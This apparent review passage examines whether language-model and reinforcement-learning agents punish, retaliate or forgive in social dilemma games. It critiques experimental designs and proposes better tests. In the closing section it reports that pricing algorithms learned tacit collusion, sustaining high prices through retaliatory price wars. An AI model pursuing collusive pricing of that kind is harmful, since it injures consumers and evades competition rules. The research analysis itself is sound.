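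Those tests still provide weak evidence about what punishment can do without a shared rule. Groups that only voted lasted 27 rounds on average, compared with 16 for groups with neither the vote nor the information about others. If punishment remained available in both cases, it was not enough to save the groups that had no agreed limit. But agents in those groups could not see what their neighbours had done, so they had little basis for punishing anyone.

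It's also unclear whether punishing cost the models anything. The parameter table in the preprint by Gupta and colleagues sets the penalty at 10 and the punisher's cost at 0, although their general description of the game requires a cost above zero. If the language models played with the values in the table, these simulations provide no evidence about costly punishment.

DeepSeek-R1 did best in the lake where fish reproduced quickly, often lasting close to the full 50 rounds, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 lasted about 30. By the end, DeepSeek-R1 agents called for strict limits on effort "with penalties" in one of their proposed rules, while the GPT-4o rules published beside it only encouraged restraint. Punishment may have helped R1's groups last longer, but survival times do not show how often either model punished, or whether R1's groups would have survived without punishment.

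Agents can also discipline one another by refusing to help. In the donor game, one player gives up some resources so that another gains more. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2024 study of this game by Vallinder and Hughes, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, as an example of how generosity can evolve through reciprocity and reputation. Generosity that depends on a partner's reputation is not evidence of costly punishment, because a donor who gives nothing to a stingy partner saves resources, whereas a punisher loses some. To show that punishment helps, an experiment would have to compare donor games with and without the option for players to give up some of their own resources to reduce a partner's.

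### Agents with instructions to punish

A language model can also punish because its prompt tells it to. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2025) used the diner's dilemma, in which people agree to split a restaurant bill and each is tempted to order an expensive meal at the others' expense. Eight agents, all running Llama 3 70B, played in two groups of four and could punish those who ordered the expensive meal.

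The prompt gave each agent one of four strategies. Cooperator-punishers order the budget meal and punish anyone who doesn't. Moralists do the same but also punish those who fail to punish. Easy-going cooperators order the budget meal and never punish. Reluctant cooperators order the premium meal until someone punishes them, and cooperate from then on.

The agents nearly always did what their strategies required. This shows that Llama 3 70B can follow an instruction to punish, but not that it would punish without one. An agent with the easy-going strategy, running on the same model, did not punish.

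The spread of punishment through the group is not evidence of a disposition either. After each meal, an agent compared its payoff with that of another agent and adopted the other's strategy with a probability given by

1 / (1 + e^(own payoff − other's payoff))

An agent that is 2 points behind has an 88 percent chance of switching, and one with an equal payoff switches half the time. The formula that sets these probabilities, rather than the model's judgement, determines whether an agent becomes a punisher. Some groups kept switching between the moralist and cooperator-punisher strategies after the reluctant cooperators had disappeared, because both strategies then earned the same and the formula still made agents switch half the time.

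Warnakulasuriya and colleagues ran six simulations, one for each combination of two starting groups and three punishment settings. When the penalty was three or six times the punisher's cost, the punishing strategies replaced the reluctant cooperators. When the prompt left the amounts to the model, the reluctant cooperators took over. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues suggest that the penalties Llama 3 chose were too small to make cooperation worthwhile.

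That choice of penalty is the experiment's closest measure of the model's own inclination, and it suggests a preference for mild punishment. But the evidence comes from two runs of a 2024 model whose agents already had instructions about whom to punish. A better test would leave the strategies out of the prompt, tell each agent what punishing costs, and see whether any agent pays to punish the diner who orders the expensive meal.

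## Whom language models punish, and whether they strike back

In an experiment with six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of small open-weight models, three sizes mainly fined generous players, while the largest mainly fined free riders. The experiment found no retaliation, but the agents had little chance to retaliate because their prompts never included the information that anyone had fined them. Repeated two-player games give better evidence about retaliation. In these games, GPT-4 never forgave a partner after a single betrayal. Among newer models, GPT-5.5 usually kept cooperating after a partner exploited it, while Mistral Large 3 usually did not.

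### Two separate measurements

Antisocial punishment is defined by what the target contributed, and retaliation by what the target did to the punisher. A player who fines the group's most generous member in the opening round is punishing antisocially but not retaliating, because there is nothing yet to retaliate for. A cooperator who fines a free rider in return for an earlier fine is retaliating, but not antisocially. In people the two often coincide, because free riders who are fined tend to blame the high contributors.

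Teo measured both targeting and retaliation in the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models, using a neutral prompt. The targeting slope is the slope of a straight line fitted to the punishment each agent received against the amount it contributed. A slope of 0.62 means an agent received 0.62 more units of punishment for each extra token it put in the pot, while a negative slope means low contributors received more punishment. For retaliation, Teo used the correlation between fines received in one round and fines sent in the next, which should be clearly positive if agents retaliate.

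| Model size | Final contribution, no punishment | Final contribution, with punishment | Change | Slope, all rounds | Slope, round 1 | Retaliation correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 1.5B | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | 0.62 | 1.41 | 0.02 |
| 3B | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| 7B | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | 0.54 | −0.54 | −0.13 |
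| 14B | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | 0.41 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| 32B | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | −0.25 | −0.30 | 0.04 |

### Why would a model fine the generous?

Neither spite nor inequity aversion explains a positive slope, where players punish high contributors more than low contributors. A fixed spite weight gives a player no reason to prefer one target over another, and inequity aversion would lead players to punish low contributors, who come out ahead in a public goods game.

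Teo suggests that the models punish by reflex, picking out the most conspicuous contributor before anyone has sent a fine. The first-round slopes support this at 1.5B and 14B but contradict it at 7B, where agents fined low contributors in the first round and high contributors over the whole game. The 7B agents that received more punishment sent slightly less in the next round, which is evidence against revenge by free riders, the explanation this reversal would suggest in a human group.

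The smaller models may simply have been echoing numbers. In the sample prompt, Member A put in 14 tokens, Member B 8 and Member C 11, and the model has to reply with a number from 0 to 10 for each. A model that tends to repeat the numbers it has just read will fine the biggest contributor most, whatever the fine means. An experimenter could test this by printing an irrelevant number, such as a locker number, beside each name. If the fines followed the locker numbers, they would not be evidence that the models were punishing generosity.

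The slope also measures antisocial punishment only loosely, because a fine is antisocial when the target contributed at least as much as the punisher. If a model fines everyone equally, its slope is zero, but roughly half of its fines hit players who contributed at least as much as it did. The 0.5B and 3B models, whose slopes are flat, could therefore be doing a lot of antisocial punishment. The slope can also rise without any antisocial punishment, for example if an agent that contributed 20 tokens imposes a larger fine on a partner who gave 10 than on one who gave 5. Sorting the fines by whether the target gave less than the punisher, as Herrmann and colleagues did with people, would avoid both problems.

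The 32B model fined low contributors more, as people in most cities do. The slope of fines against contributions did not change steadily with model size, so the results do not show that larger models punish more sensibly. Teo reports that the slopes shifted considerably with the wording of the prompt, and treats the pattern as a secondary finding that needs replication. All six models belong to one family from 2024.

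### Contributions fell, whatever the fine was called

At every size, agents contributed less in the final round when they could punish. In the human data that Teo uses for comparison, the option to punish raised final contributions from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens. That is a demanding benchmark, since punishment did not raise contributions in some of the cities where researchers have run this game.

Teo repeated the punishment games with models of four sizes, using different names for the same sanction. The table above uses "deduction", and the other names were "fee", "points" and "punishment". Models contributed less than in the game without sanctions in 15 of the 16 combinations of size and name. The exception was the 7B model with "fee", which contributed 0.47 tokens more. The harshest name, "punishment", produced the highest contributions of the four at 1.5B, 14B and 32B.

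The effect is therefore fairly consistent in direction but varies in size. The 14B model contributed 10.70 tokens in the final round when the prompt called the sanction "punishment" and 5.92 when it called it "points". This difference of almost 5 tokens is more than twice the drop in the table.

### Could these agents have retaliated?

Teo concludes from the near-zero correlations that the models do not retaliate. That conclusion is hard to accept given the prompts, which Teo says the appendix reproduces exactly.

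When an agent decides whom to fine, its prompt lists its own contribution in the current round, the other three agents' contributions, and the price of a fine. The prompt contains nothing about earlier rounds, so an agent that lost 30 tokens to fines in the previous round would get the same kind of prompt as one that lost none. Even a model that retaliated at every opportunity would therefore show a correlation near zero.

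The prompt for the contribution decision does include a history. Each line gives the agent's contribution, the others' contributions and the tokens it earned. In the printed example, an agent that put in 12 tokens while the others put in 10, 14 and 8 earned 25.6. That is exactly what the game pays before any fines:

(20 − 12) + 0.4 × (12 + 10 + 14 + 8) = 25.6

If the program subtracted fines from this figure during the punishment games, an agent could have noticed that its earnings were too low and inferred that someone had fined it. But it could only have done so while choosing a contribution, because it no longer had the history when it chose whom to fine.

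People retaliate even when they don't know who fined them, so anonymity alone would not have prevented retaliation. But people know how much they lost, and Teo's agents did not when they chose whom to fine. The small correlations at 7B and 14B need not reflect any reaction to fines. An agent that contributes a lot in every round may receive many fines in every round, and if high contributors also happen to send more fines, fines sent and received will be positively correlated.

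Failed replies add further error to the results, because the program recorded a fine of zero when it could not find a number in an agent's answer. Teo argues that this hardly affects the slopes and correlations because they are relative measures. Random failures would not change the signs of these measures but would pull both towards zero, making a modest tendency to retaliate look even smaller. If failures happened more often in particular situations, they could distort the results in either direction.

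The missing information also matters for deterrence, since an agent that never learns of a fine has no reason to change its behaviour. The 32B results fit this. If the slope counts deduction points, each extra token contributed reduced an agent's fines by 0.25 points, worth 0.75 tokens, at a net cost of 0.6 tokens. Contributing more would then have raised an agent's earnings, yet contributions fell slightly.

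Contributions differed with the name given to the sanction, even though that name appears only in the prompt about fines. Perhaps the fines reached the agents as unexplained drops in earnings, or perhaps contributions vary by several tokens between runs. A better test of retaliation would add a line to the punishment prompt saying how many tokens the others had just taken from the agent, with that number set at random. If agents sent more fines after larger losses, they would be retaliating.

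### When withdrawing cooperation is costly

An agent can also strike back by cooperating less. Teo told agents what the other three would contribute on average and asked for their own contribution. For each one-token drop in the others' average, the 32B model cut its contribution by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens, depending on the temperature, which is close to the human range of 0.5 to 0.7. The 1.5B model cut its contribution by only 0.12 to 0.23 tokens. Holding back tokens hurts the group, but it isn't costly punishment, because the agent keeps those tokens.

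The same problem arises in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the game used in most studies of retaliation by language models. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect (not cooperate). *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which both players earn 8 points if they cooperate and 5 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 10 and the cooperator nothing. A player who retaliates by defecting against a cooperator therefore takes 8 points from the partner and gains 2 points in that round.

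Punishing a partner by defecting lowers the agent's own payoff only if it stops the partner from cooperating later. Suppose a partner defects in the first of ten rounds while the agent cooperates. The agent can then forgive the partner and cooperate for the remaining nine rounds, or defect in all nine.

| Partner after the first round | Agent forgives | Agent keeps defecting | Result of not forgiving |
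|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates whatever happens | 72 | 90 | Agent gains 18, partner loses 72 |
| Copies the agent's previous move | 72 | 50 | Agent loses 22, partner loses 32 |

Refusing to forgive lowers an agent's score only against the partner that copies its moves, a strategy known as tit for tat. Against a partner that always defects, defecting is self-protection because it earns the agent 5 points a round instead of nothing.

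### GPT-4 does not forgive

Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a program that defected once and then always cooperated, as in the first row of the table. GPT-4 cooperated at first but never again after the one defection. The result was the same when they changed the order and names of the options, the cover story and the length of the game.

Either a grudge or self-interest could explain this, because GPT-4 earned more by defecting. In another version, the prompt stated in advance that the partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate. GPT-4 then defected in every round, including the first, before the partner had done anything wrong, so it was exploiting the partner rather than taking revenge.

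When the prompt said that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, GPT-4 went back to cooperating, from the third round according to the preprint by Akata and colleagues (2023). Self-interest doesn't explain this. A selfish player would have kept defecting, since a partner's mistakes don't make cooperation more profitable in a game with a known end. The result fits retaliation better, because retaliation depends on whether the harm was deliberate. However, the remark about mistakes may also have worked as a hint, because in human writing a mention of honest mistakes often leads to forgiveness.

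Deterrence explains GPT-4's defections poorly. GPT-4 did not change its behaviour in the last round or when Akata and colleagues varied the chance of another round, though an agent that defects to teach its partner a lesson should respond to both. GPT-4 probably applied a fixed rule to any defection without an excuse.

Telling a model to be fair can make it quick to cooperate, but also quick to stop for good when its partner defects. In *GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (2023), two agents told to care about fairness cooperated nearly all the time. But after a fair agent cooperated and its partner defected, the fair agent cooperated in the next round only about 2 percent of the time, slightly less often than an agent told to be selfish.

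Other models of that period forgave more. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) reports that in 100-round games, Llama 2 settled into steady defection after 5 to 10 rounds. When the prompt contained the full history, the model gradually returned to cooperation and cooperated fully after round 50. When the prompt contained only the last ten rounds, the model kept defecting. Forgiveness that depends on prompt length probably reflects trouble with long prompts more than a forgiving disposition. Llama 3 kept defecting even with the full history.

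In richer games, language models could also be too forgiving. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) tested them as players in a variant of the board game Diplomacy, where they could disarm or fight. They kept disarming next to openly aggressive neighbours and kept attributing peaceful motives to attackers. A single defector could exploit the rest. GPT-4's harshness in a game with two options and a table of payoffs is therefore a poor guide to how a model of its generation would respond to betrayal in a long negotiation.

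### Retaliation in strategies written by newer models

Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, ran language models against 240 classical strategies and describes the models as nice (they don't defect first), provocable (they respond to defection) and generous (they return to cooperation). Describing them as a single group hides large differences between models.

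Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) compared GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using a method that Willis and colleagues had applied to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For every style of prompt, each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies instead of choosing individual moves. These strategies were turned into computer programs, which played against one another for 1,000 rounds.

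GPT-5.4 Mini's cooperative strategies cooperated with each other in every round but with aggressive strategies in only 2.6 percent of rounds. The rate against aggressive strategies was 8.8 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 29.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 63.0 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For all four models, the rates at which cooperative and aggressive strategies cooperated with each other differed by only 0.1 percentage points, or one round in 1,000. Tit for tat leaves the same gap when it cooperates in the first round and then copies an opponent that defects in the last. Averages over 25 strategies cannot show how each one works, but these suggest that the cooperative strategies mostly reciprocated their opponents' moves.

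Strategies like these are vulnerable to accidents. Zúñiga Bolívar also ran the games with a 10 percent chance that any move would flip to its opposite. He then simulated groups of 12 agents in which the more successful attitudes spread until one took over. For all 12 combinations of model and prompt, groups that started with equal numbers of each attitude ended up entirely aggressive more often when moves could flip. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 under the default prompt, the share rose from 2 to 24 percent. Retaliation is a plausible reason, since one accidental defection can start a string of deliberate ones, but the experiment did not record how strategies responded to a flipped move.

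Zúñiga Bolívar found that Gemini 2.5 Flash produced the most aggressive groups overall and GPT-5.4 Mini the most cooperative. He notes that Payne and Alloui-Cros, in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), also found Gemini models aggressive and OpenAI models cooperative in a different kind of tournament. But ranking models by aggression doesn't measure their willingness to retaliate, because an aggressive strategy may defect without provocation.

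### What exploited agents do next

In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) recorded individual decisions by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3. They told two copies of the same model how a round of the prisoner's dilemma had gone, let each copy send an apology, and then asked both for their next move. Payoffs were penalty points. In the standard version, a player who cooperated with a defector received 10 points and the defector none. Each player received 2 points if both cooperated and 6 if both defected.

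In one of the two experiments, a player who apologised could also take over some of the partner's penalty points as compensation. The table shows how often the exploited player defected next. The last column covers the half of these trials for which Ufeoshi and colleagues report the exploiter's compensation.

| Model | Exploited agents that defected next | Exploiters that paid compensation |
|---|---|---|
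| Mistral Large 3 | 59 of 60 | 30 of 30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39 of 60 | 8 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 of 60 | 14 of 30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 60 | 29 of 30 |

Gemini's responses look most like retaliation that stops once the offender makes amends. All eight exploited agents that received compensation cooperated next, while 18 of the 22 that received only an apology defected. The payments averaged 5 points, enough to turn penalties of 10 and 0 into 5 each. The same pattern could therefore come from an agent that dislikes being behind, or from a cautious one that takes the payment as a sign that its partner will now cooperate. The exploiters chose whether to pay, so the comparison can't establish that the payments caused the cooperation.

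Some Gemini messages contained an explicit threat. One exploited agent wrote, "If you keep choosing OptionA, I will have to switch to OptionA." Option A was defection, so the message was an attempt to deter further defection. Both agents cooperated in the next round.

GPT-5.5 may be less forgiving than its 2 defections in 60 suggest, because its exploiters nearly always paid compensation. In the experiment without compensation, exploited GPT-5.5 agents defected in about a third of trials, although most of those prompts also described an earlier round. Payment made no visible difference for Mistral, since 29 of the 30 exploited agents that received compensation defected.

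Much of Claude's defection was probably not retaliation. After rounds in which both agents had cooperated, both defected in at least 10 of 30 trials. Claude agents therefore defected at least a third of the time after mutual cooperation, compared with 47 percent of the time after a partner had exploited them. Some of their messages proposed "cooperating" by choosing Option A, which suggests that they had confused the two options.

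Mistral's near-perfect record of striking back raises the same doubt. In the 30 trials where the exploited agent sent the message, it apologised every time, urged both sides to choose Option A for the sake of future cooperation, and then chose it. If it believed Option A was the cooperative choice, it wasn't retaliating. Ufeoshi and colleagues leave open whether this was confusion or persuasion, since Mistral agents that had exploited their partner recommended Option B more often.

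Even deliberate retaliation in the next round would not have raised these agents' own penalties, because defecting lowers an agent's penalty whatever the partner does. A variant of the compensation option could measure costly retaliation in the same models. Instead of taking over a partner's penalty points, an exploited agent could accept one extra point to add three to its partner's total. If it did so when no further round would follow, neither self-protection nor the hope of better treatment could explain the choice.

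## What reward-maximising agents learn to do with the power to punish

Agents trained only on their own reward soon learn to attack rivals when doing so gets them more food, but they rarely learn to punish when punishing lowers their own reward. The most direct test is in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023), where no population learned to punish defectors if punishing lowered the punisher's net reward, and every population did if it raised that reward slightly. Pricing algorithms are the main exception, because they can learn to answer a price cut with a price war.

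These agents have no built-in concern for others and have not learned from human text, so any habit of punishing must come from the rewards.

### Two agents, some apples and a beam

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced simulated worlds in which an agent has to learn both whether to cooperate or defect and how to do so.

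To check that such a world is still a social dilemma, they sort trained policies into cooperative and defecting ones by some measure of behaviour. They then let the policies play whole episodes against each other and record the average totals. The total is R for each agent if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator S. The world is a sequential social dilemma if

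R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and either T > R or P > S

The first three conditions make mutual cooperation better than mutual defection, better than being exploited, and better than an even chance of exploiting or being exploited. The fourth gives agents a reason to defect, either greed (T > R) or fear (P > S).

The main example is a game called Gathering. Two agents move around a grid and earn 1 point for each apple they walk over. Each apple reappears in the same place after a fixed delay. Each agent can also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a fixed time. Neither agent gains or loses points from a hit.

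Each agent learned with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much future reward each move will bring. It usually made the move with the highest estimate, but sometimes made a random one to explore. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often where apples returned slowly and where a hit removed the rival for longer. They rarely fired at each other where apples were plentiful.

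A hypothetical example shows why scarcity matters. Suppose the field produces one apple every five steps and two agents share them equally, so each eats 0.1 apples per step. An agent that spends ten steps aiming loses one apple. If the hit removes its rival for 25 steps, the attacker eats 0.2 apples per step in that time, which is 2.5 apples more than it would have eaten by sharing. The attack therefore earns a net 1.5 apples. If the field produces more apples than one agent can pick, the attacker gains nothing by removing its rival and wastes the ten steps.

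Leibo and colleagues treat frequent use of the beam in Gathering as defection and not attacking as cooperation. The beam is therefore a weapon for competition rather than punishment. Firing it takes a little time, but the agent makes up for this with the extra apples it collects, and it has the same reason to fire whatever its rival has done.

Agents also fired more when they gave more weight to future rewards, probably because the extra apples come only after the hit. Agents with larger networks fired more too, since hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. Deterrence would also require patience and skill, but both led to more fighting in this game.

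### Exclusion that saved the apples

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, made the resource easier to destroy. Twelve agents pick apples in episodes of 1,000 steps. An empty spot has a 10 percent chance per step of growing a new apple if more than four apples remain within two squares. The chance is 5 percent with three or four apples nearby, 1 percent with one or two, and zero with none, so a patch the agents strip bare stays bare until the next episode.

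A single hit from the beam removes an agent for 25 steps. The hit doesn't directly change any agent's score, but the target can't eat during that time, and the agent firing the beam loses time chasing and aiming.

Training went through three phases. For about the first 900 episodes, the agents wandered and ate what they found. They got no benefit from the beam and soon stopped using it. They then became so good at finding apples that they stripped the map halfway through each episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. From about episode 1,500, they began to hit one another when apples were scarce, and later they also did so when apples were less scarce. The total harvest recovered to slightly above its original level.

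Perolat and colleagues attribute this to fewer agents eating, although it looks like punishment restoring cooperation. At any moment some agents were out of the game, so the apples had time to grow back without any agent having to learn restraint. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents often exhausted the apples before the episode ended.

In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents could use the beam. It drove the others out of one part of the map and harvested that part sustainably, while they stripped the rest. It also collected more apples than they did. When all agents had the beam and walls divided the map into rooms with one entrance each, the first agent to learn to guard a room could take most of the apples for a long time.

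The best name for this behaviour is exclusion. Later in training, agents that used the beam earned more reward than those that did not, however many others used it, so a selfish agent would always choose to use it. But the group's total reward was highest when seven agents did not use the beam, and lower when every agent did.

Some hits might still have been punishment. To find out, a researcher could compare how often agents hit those that had just taken the last apple in a patch with how often they hit equally close agents that had left some. If agents hit those that had destroyed a patch more often, even with no apples nearby to compete for, competition would be a poor explanation.

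### Time-outs and fines

Perolat and colleagues based their game on experiments in which people could pay a fee to fine one another. They replaced the fine with a time-out because they considered an effect inside the game more realistic than a change in scores. The time-out makes it harder to tell whether an agent is punishing to change the target's behaviour or to get the target out of the way, because it frees up apples immediately, even if the target learns nothing. A fined target can go on eating, so a selfish agent gains from a fine only if the target behaves better afterwards.

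Later games use time-outs, fines or both. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) uses a time-out in HarvestPatch, another game about regrowing apples. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) has a similar beam in OpenHarvest, where each of five agents receives written instructions that only its own points count. In Clean Up, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a river. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) uses a version with a fine that also reduces the punisher's own reward, though its agents also have a built-in concern for reputation. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) combines the fine with a time-out.

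| Game | What the target loses | What the user pays |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering (Leibo and colleagues) | A fixed time, after two hits | Time |
| Commons game (Perolat and colleagues) | 25 steps | Time |
| HarvestPatch | 50 steps | Time |
| OpenHarvest | 12 steps and the walk back | Time |
| Clean Up (McKee and colleagues) | 50 points | 1 point |
| Cleanup (*Beyond Scalar Rewards*) | 50 points and 25 steps | 1 point |

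Only the fine in McKee and colleagues' version is clearly costly punishment. It takes 50 times as much from the target as from the punisher, compared with 3 times as much in most human experiments. When McKee and colleagues had people play, they lowered the ratio to 10 to 1, with the target losing 40 points and the punisher losing 4.

### Why agents rarely learn to punish at a loss

The earlier public goods example with one free rider shows the difficulty. He earns 44 tokens a round if no one fines him, and 29 if a contributor pays 5 tokens to do so. He would earn 32 if he contributed. The contributor who fines him gains 8 tokens a round, but only once he starts contributing.

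Suppose the free rider is a simple learner that keeps one estimate of what free riding earns and another of what contributing earns. After each round it moves the estimate for the option it chose a tenth of the way towards the payoff it received:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (payoff − old estimate)

Its estimates start at the correct values of 44 and 32. After n fines in a row, the estimate for free riding is

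29 + 15 × 0.9^n

This falls below 32 only after 16 fines. By then the punisher has spent 80 tokens and needs another ten rounds of full cooperation to earn them back.

The punisher is also learning, and its payoff doesn't improve during those 16 rounds. It earns 19 tokens when it punishes and 24 when it doesn't, so its estimate of the value of punishing falls. If it acts on these estimates, it will stop punishing long before the sixteenth fine.

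Accidental punishment during exploration doesn't solve the problem. If the punisher fines the free rider in one round out of ten, free riding still earns 42.5 tokens on average, far more than the 32 from contributing. She would have to impose the 15-token fine in more than 80 percent of rounds to make free riding the worse choice. The free rider therefore learns to contribute only if she already punishes reliably, which she has no reason to do until he has learned.

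An agent may not learn that punishing works even when it does. Once the free rider starts contributing, the agent earns 32 tokens in the next round whether or not it fined anyone in the last one. To learn the value of punishing, it has to connect the tokens it paid with a benefit that arrives many rounds later and also reaches second-order free riders, who never paid to punish.

An agent that could predict how others learn might anticipate the benefit. The agents in Gathering can't make such predictions, because each one treats its rival's learning as a slow change in its environment.

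Punishment also can't change a target's behaviour unless the target is still learning or follows a trained policy that takes past fines into account. A target that is still learning has to try contributing now and then, or it won't find out that contributing has become the better choice.

### Punishing at a loss and punishing for a profit

Dasgupta and Musolesi tested whether a good reputation could make up for the reward an agent loses by punishing. Five agents played the prisoner's dilemma for 2,000 episodes of ten rounds. After each round, agents could punish their own partner, a player in someone else's game, or both, depending on the condition. In half the conditions, they also chose their partners at the start of each episode. The researchers ran each condition 20 times.

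Every agent had a public reputation score, which rose by 1 when it cooperated and fell by 1 when it defected. Punishing a defector raised the punisher's score by 2, and punishing a cooperator lowered it by 3. An agent with a good score could attract more partners and so play more games, which might make up for the reward it lost by punishing.

Each punishment cost the punisher 10 points and the target 3, but an agent that punished a defector got some points back. Dasgupta and Musolesi compared two refunds:

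| Target and refund | Punisher's net result | Target's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Defector, refund of 7 | −3 | 3 |
| Defector, refund of 12 | +2 | 3 |
| Cooperator, no refund | −10 | 3 |

With the refund of 7, none of the populations learned to punish, and all ended up defecting. Partner choice and reputation did not change this. With the refund of 12, every population learned to punish defectors and mostly cooperated.

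The first result is good evidence that a better reputation does not automatically make up for what an agent loses by punishing. One likely reason is that the benefits of reputation come late, and the agents multiplied future rewards by 0.9 for each step, so a benefit ten decisions away counted for only 35 percent of its value. The part of the agent that decided whether to punish also received only the two players' latest moves as input, without their reputations.

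But the test made punishment hard to learn, because punishers lost 3 points to take 3 from a defector. The result doesn't show whether the same agents would learn to punish if they could take more points than they lost. Random exploration also put little pressure on defectors. The punishing network chose at random at least 20 percent of the time, so it punished by accident in about one decision out of ten, and a defector lost an average of 0.3 points per decision as a result.

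The second result isn't evidence of costly punishment, because an agent earns 2 points by punishing a defector and would do so even if the defector never changed its behaviour. The rules also specify which targets earn the reward, so the agents did not have to develop a norm themselves.

One weakness of bounties is that they disappear when everyone cooperates. In populations with direct punishment, agents learned to punish only defectors, and cooperation rose quickly from about episode 350. With fewer defectors to punish, agents punished less, which eased the pressure on the remaining defectors. About 10 percent of agents kept defecting when agents could choose their partners, while cooperation and punishment rose and fell in small cycles when they could not.

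Populations with only third-party punishment cooperated more than those with only direct punishment. Populations with both kinds cooperated the most but earned the least, because they kept punishing some cooperators, and each time the punisher lost 10 points and the target lost 3. Populations with only direct punishment earned the most because they ended up punishing the least.

Some of the difference in cooperation between direct and third-party punishment may come from the information agents had, and not from who did the punishing. When deciding whether to cooperate, agents in the third-party conditions could see reputations, while those in the direct conditions saw only the last moves. Dasgupta and Musolesi gave each condition the information that had worked best for it in earlier trials.

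Agents that could use direct punishment often punished cooperators early in training. The exploration rate started at 89 percent, so most early punishments were random and need not reflect spite. Punishment became rare once agents had learned that it lost them 10 points and earned them nothing.

### When cooperators have to punish

*Emergence of cooperation under punishment* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) avoids the difficulty of learning to punish by making punishment automatic. It places 10,000 players on a square grid, where each plays the prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. In each round, every cooperator has a 20 percent chance of punishing all its defecting neighbours. The players learn only whether to cooperate.

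In each game, the players earned 1 each if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 1.1 and the cooperator lost 0.1. Each player kept a table of estimated long-run payoffs, with one row for each possible number of cooperators among itself and its neighbours. The learning rate was 0.1, the weight on the next round was 0.9, and the exploration rate was 1 percent.

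Without punishment, about 47 percent of players cooperated. When punishing reduced the punisher's payoff only slightly, cooperation increased steadily with the size of the penalty. When each punishment reduced the punisher's payoff by 0.4, cooperation depended sharply on the penalty, falling to almost zero at 0.62 but becoming widespread at 0.63.

Only cooperators bore the cost of punishing, so a player could avoid it by defecting. Weak, costly punishment was therefore worse than none. At a cost of 0.4, players switched to cooperation at a punishment ratio of about 1.6 to 1.

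The payoffs partly explain this threshold. A player gains 0.1 by defecting against a neighbour, whatever the neighbour does. A cooperating neighbour punishes defection one time in five, so the expected loss is a fifth of the penalty. If payoffs add up across neighbours, the penalty must exceed 0.5 for the loss to outweigh the gain. It must be higher still if some neighbours defect, because a cooperator gives up some of its own payoff to punish them.

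Chance could also decide the outcome. Two populations had identical settings, including a penalty of 1 and a punishment cost of 0.525. In both, most players defected at first and small clusters of cooperators formed. In one population the clusters grew and merged until cooperators dominated, while in the other they died out. When Zhao and colleagues gradually raised the cost and then lowered it again, the level of cooperation at a given cost depended on whether the cost was rising or falling. Lowering the cost to its earlier level may therefore not restore cooperation once it has collapsed.

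In the population where cooperation spread, players learned to cooperate when at least two players in their neighbourhood, including themselves, were cooperating, and to defect otherwise. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this can be seen as a way of punishing defectors, but withdrawing cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma raises the player's own payoff in that round. Costly punishment was a fixed rule in the experiment, so the results show how learners respond to it but not whether they would choose to use it.

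### Price wars

Pricing algorithms can learn to retaliate without being programmed to. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020) had Q-learning algorithms repeatedly set prices for competing firms. Each algorithm maximised its own firm's profit and could take the previous period's prices into account. The algorithms learned to charge more than competing firms normally would, although they could not communicate.

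The researchers then forced one algorithm to cut its price. Its rival cut its price in response, and a temporary price war followed before prices returned to their earlier high level. This response is stronger evidence that retaliation helped keep prices high than the high prices alone, which might have meant only that the algorithms had not discovered that undercutting was profitable.

A short price war can deter undercutting. Suppose each firm earns 10 per period at high prices, 15 in a period when it undercuts its rival, and 5 during a price war. A firm that undercuts gains an extra 5 once. If firms value each period at 95 percent of the one before, a one-period price war costs the undercutter 4.75, slightly less than it gained. A two-period war costs about 9.3, so the firm does better by keeping its price high.

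Several obstacles to learning punishment are smaller here. With only two firms, no bystanders share the benefit of retaliation. The algorithms can respond directly to the last prices, so a price cut can bring a reaction in the next period. Cutting the price is also an ordinary move that an algorithm tries often during training, whereas a fine is a separate action that at first only loses money for the agent imposing it.

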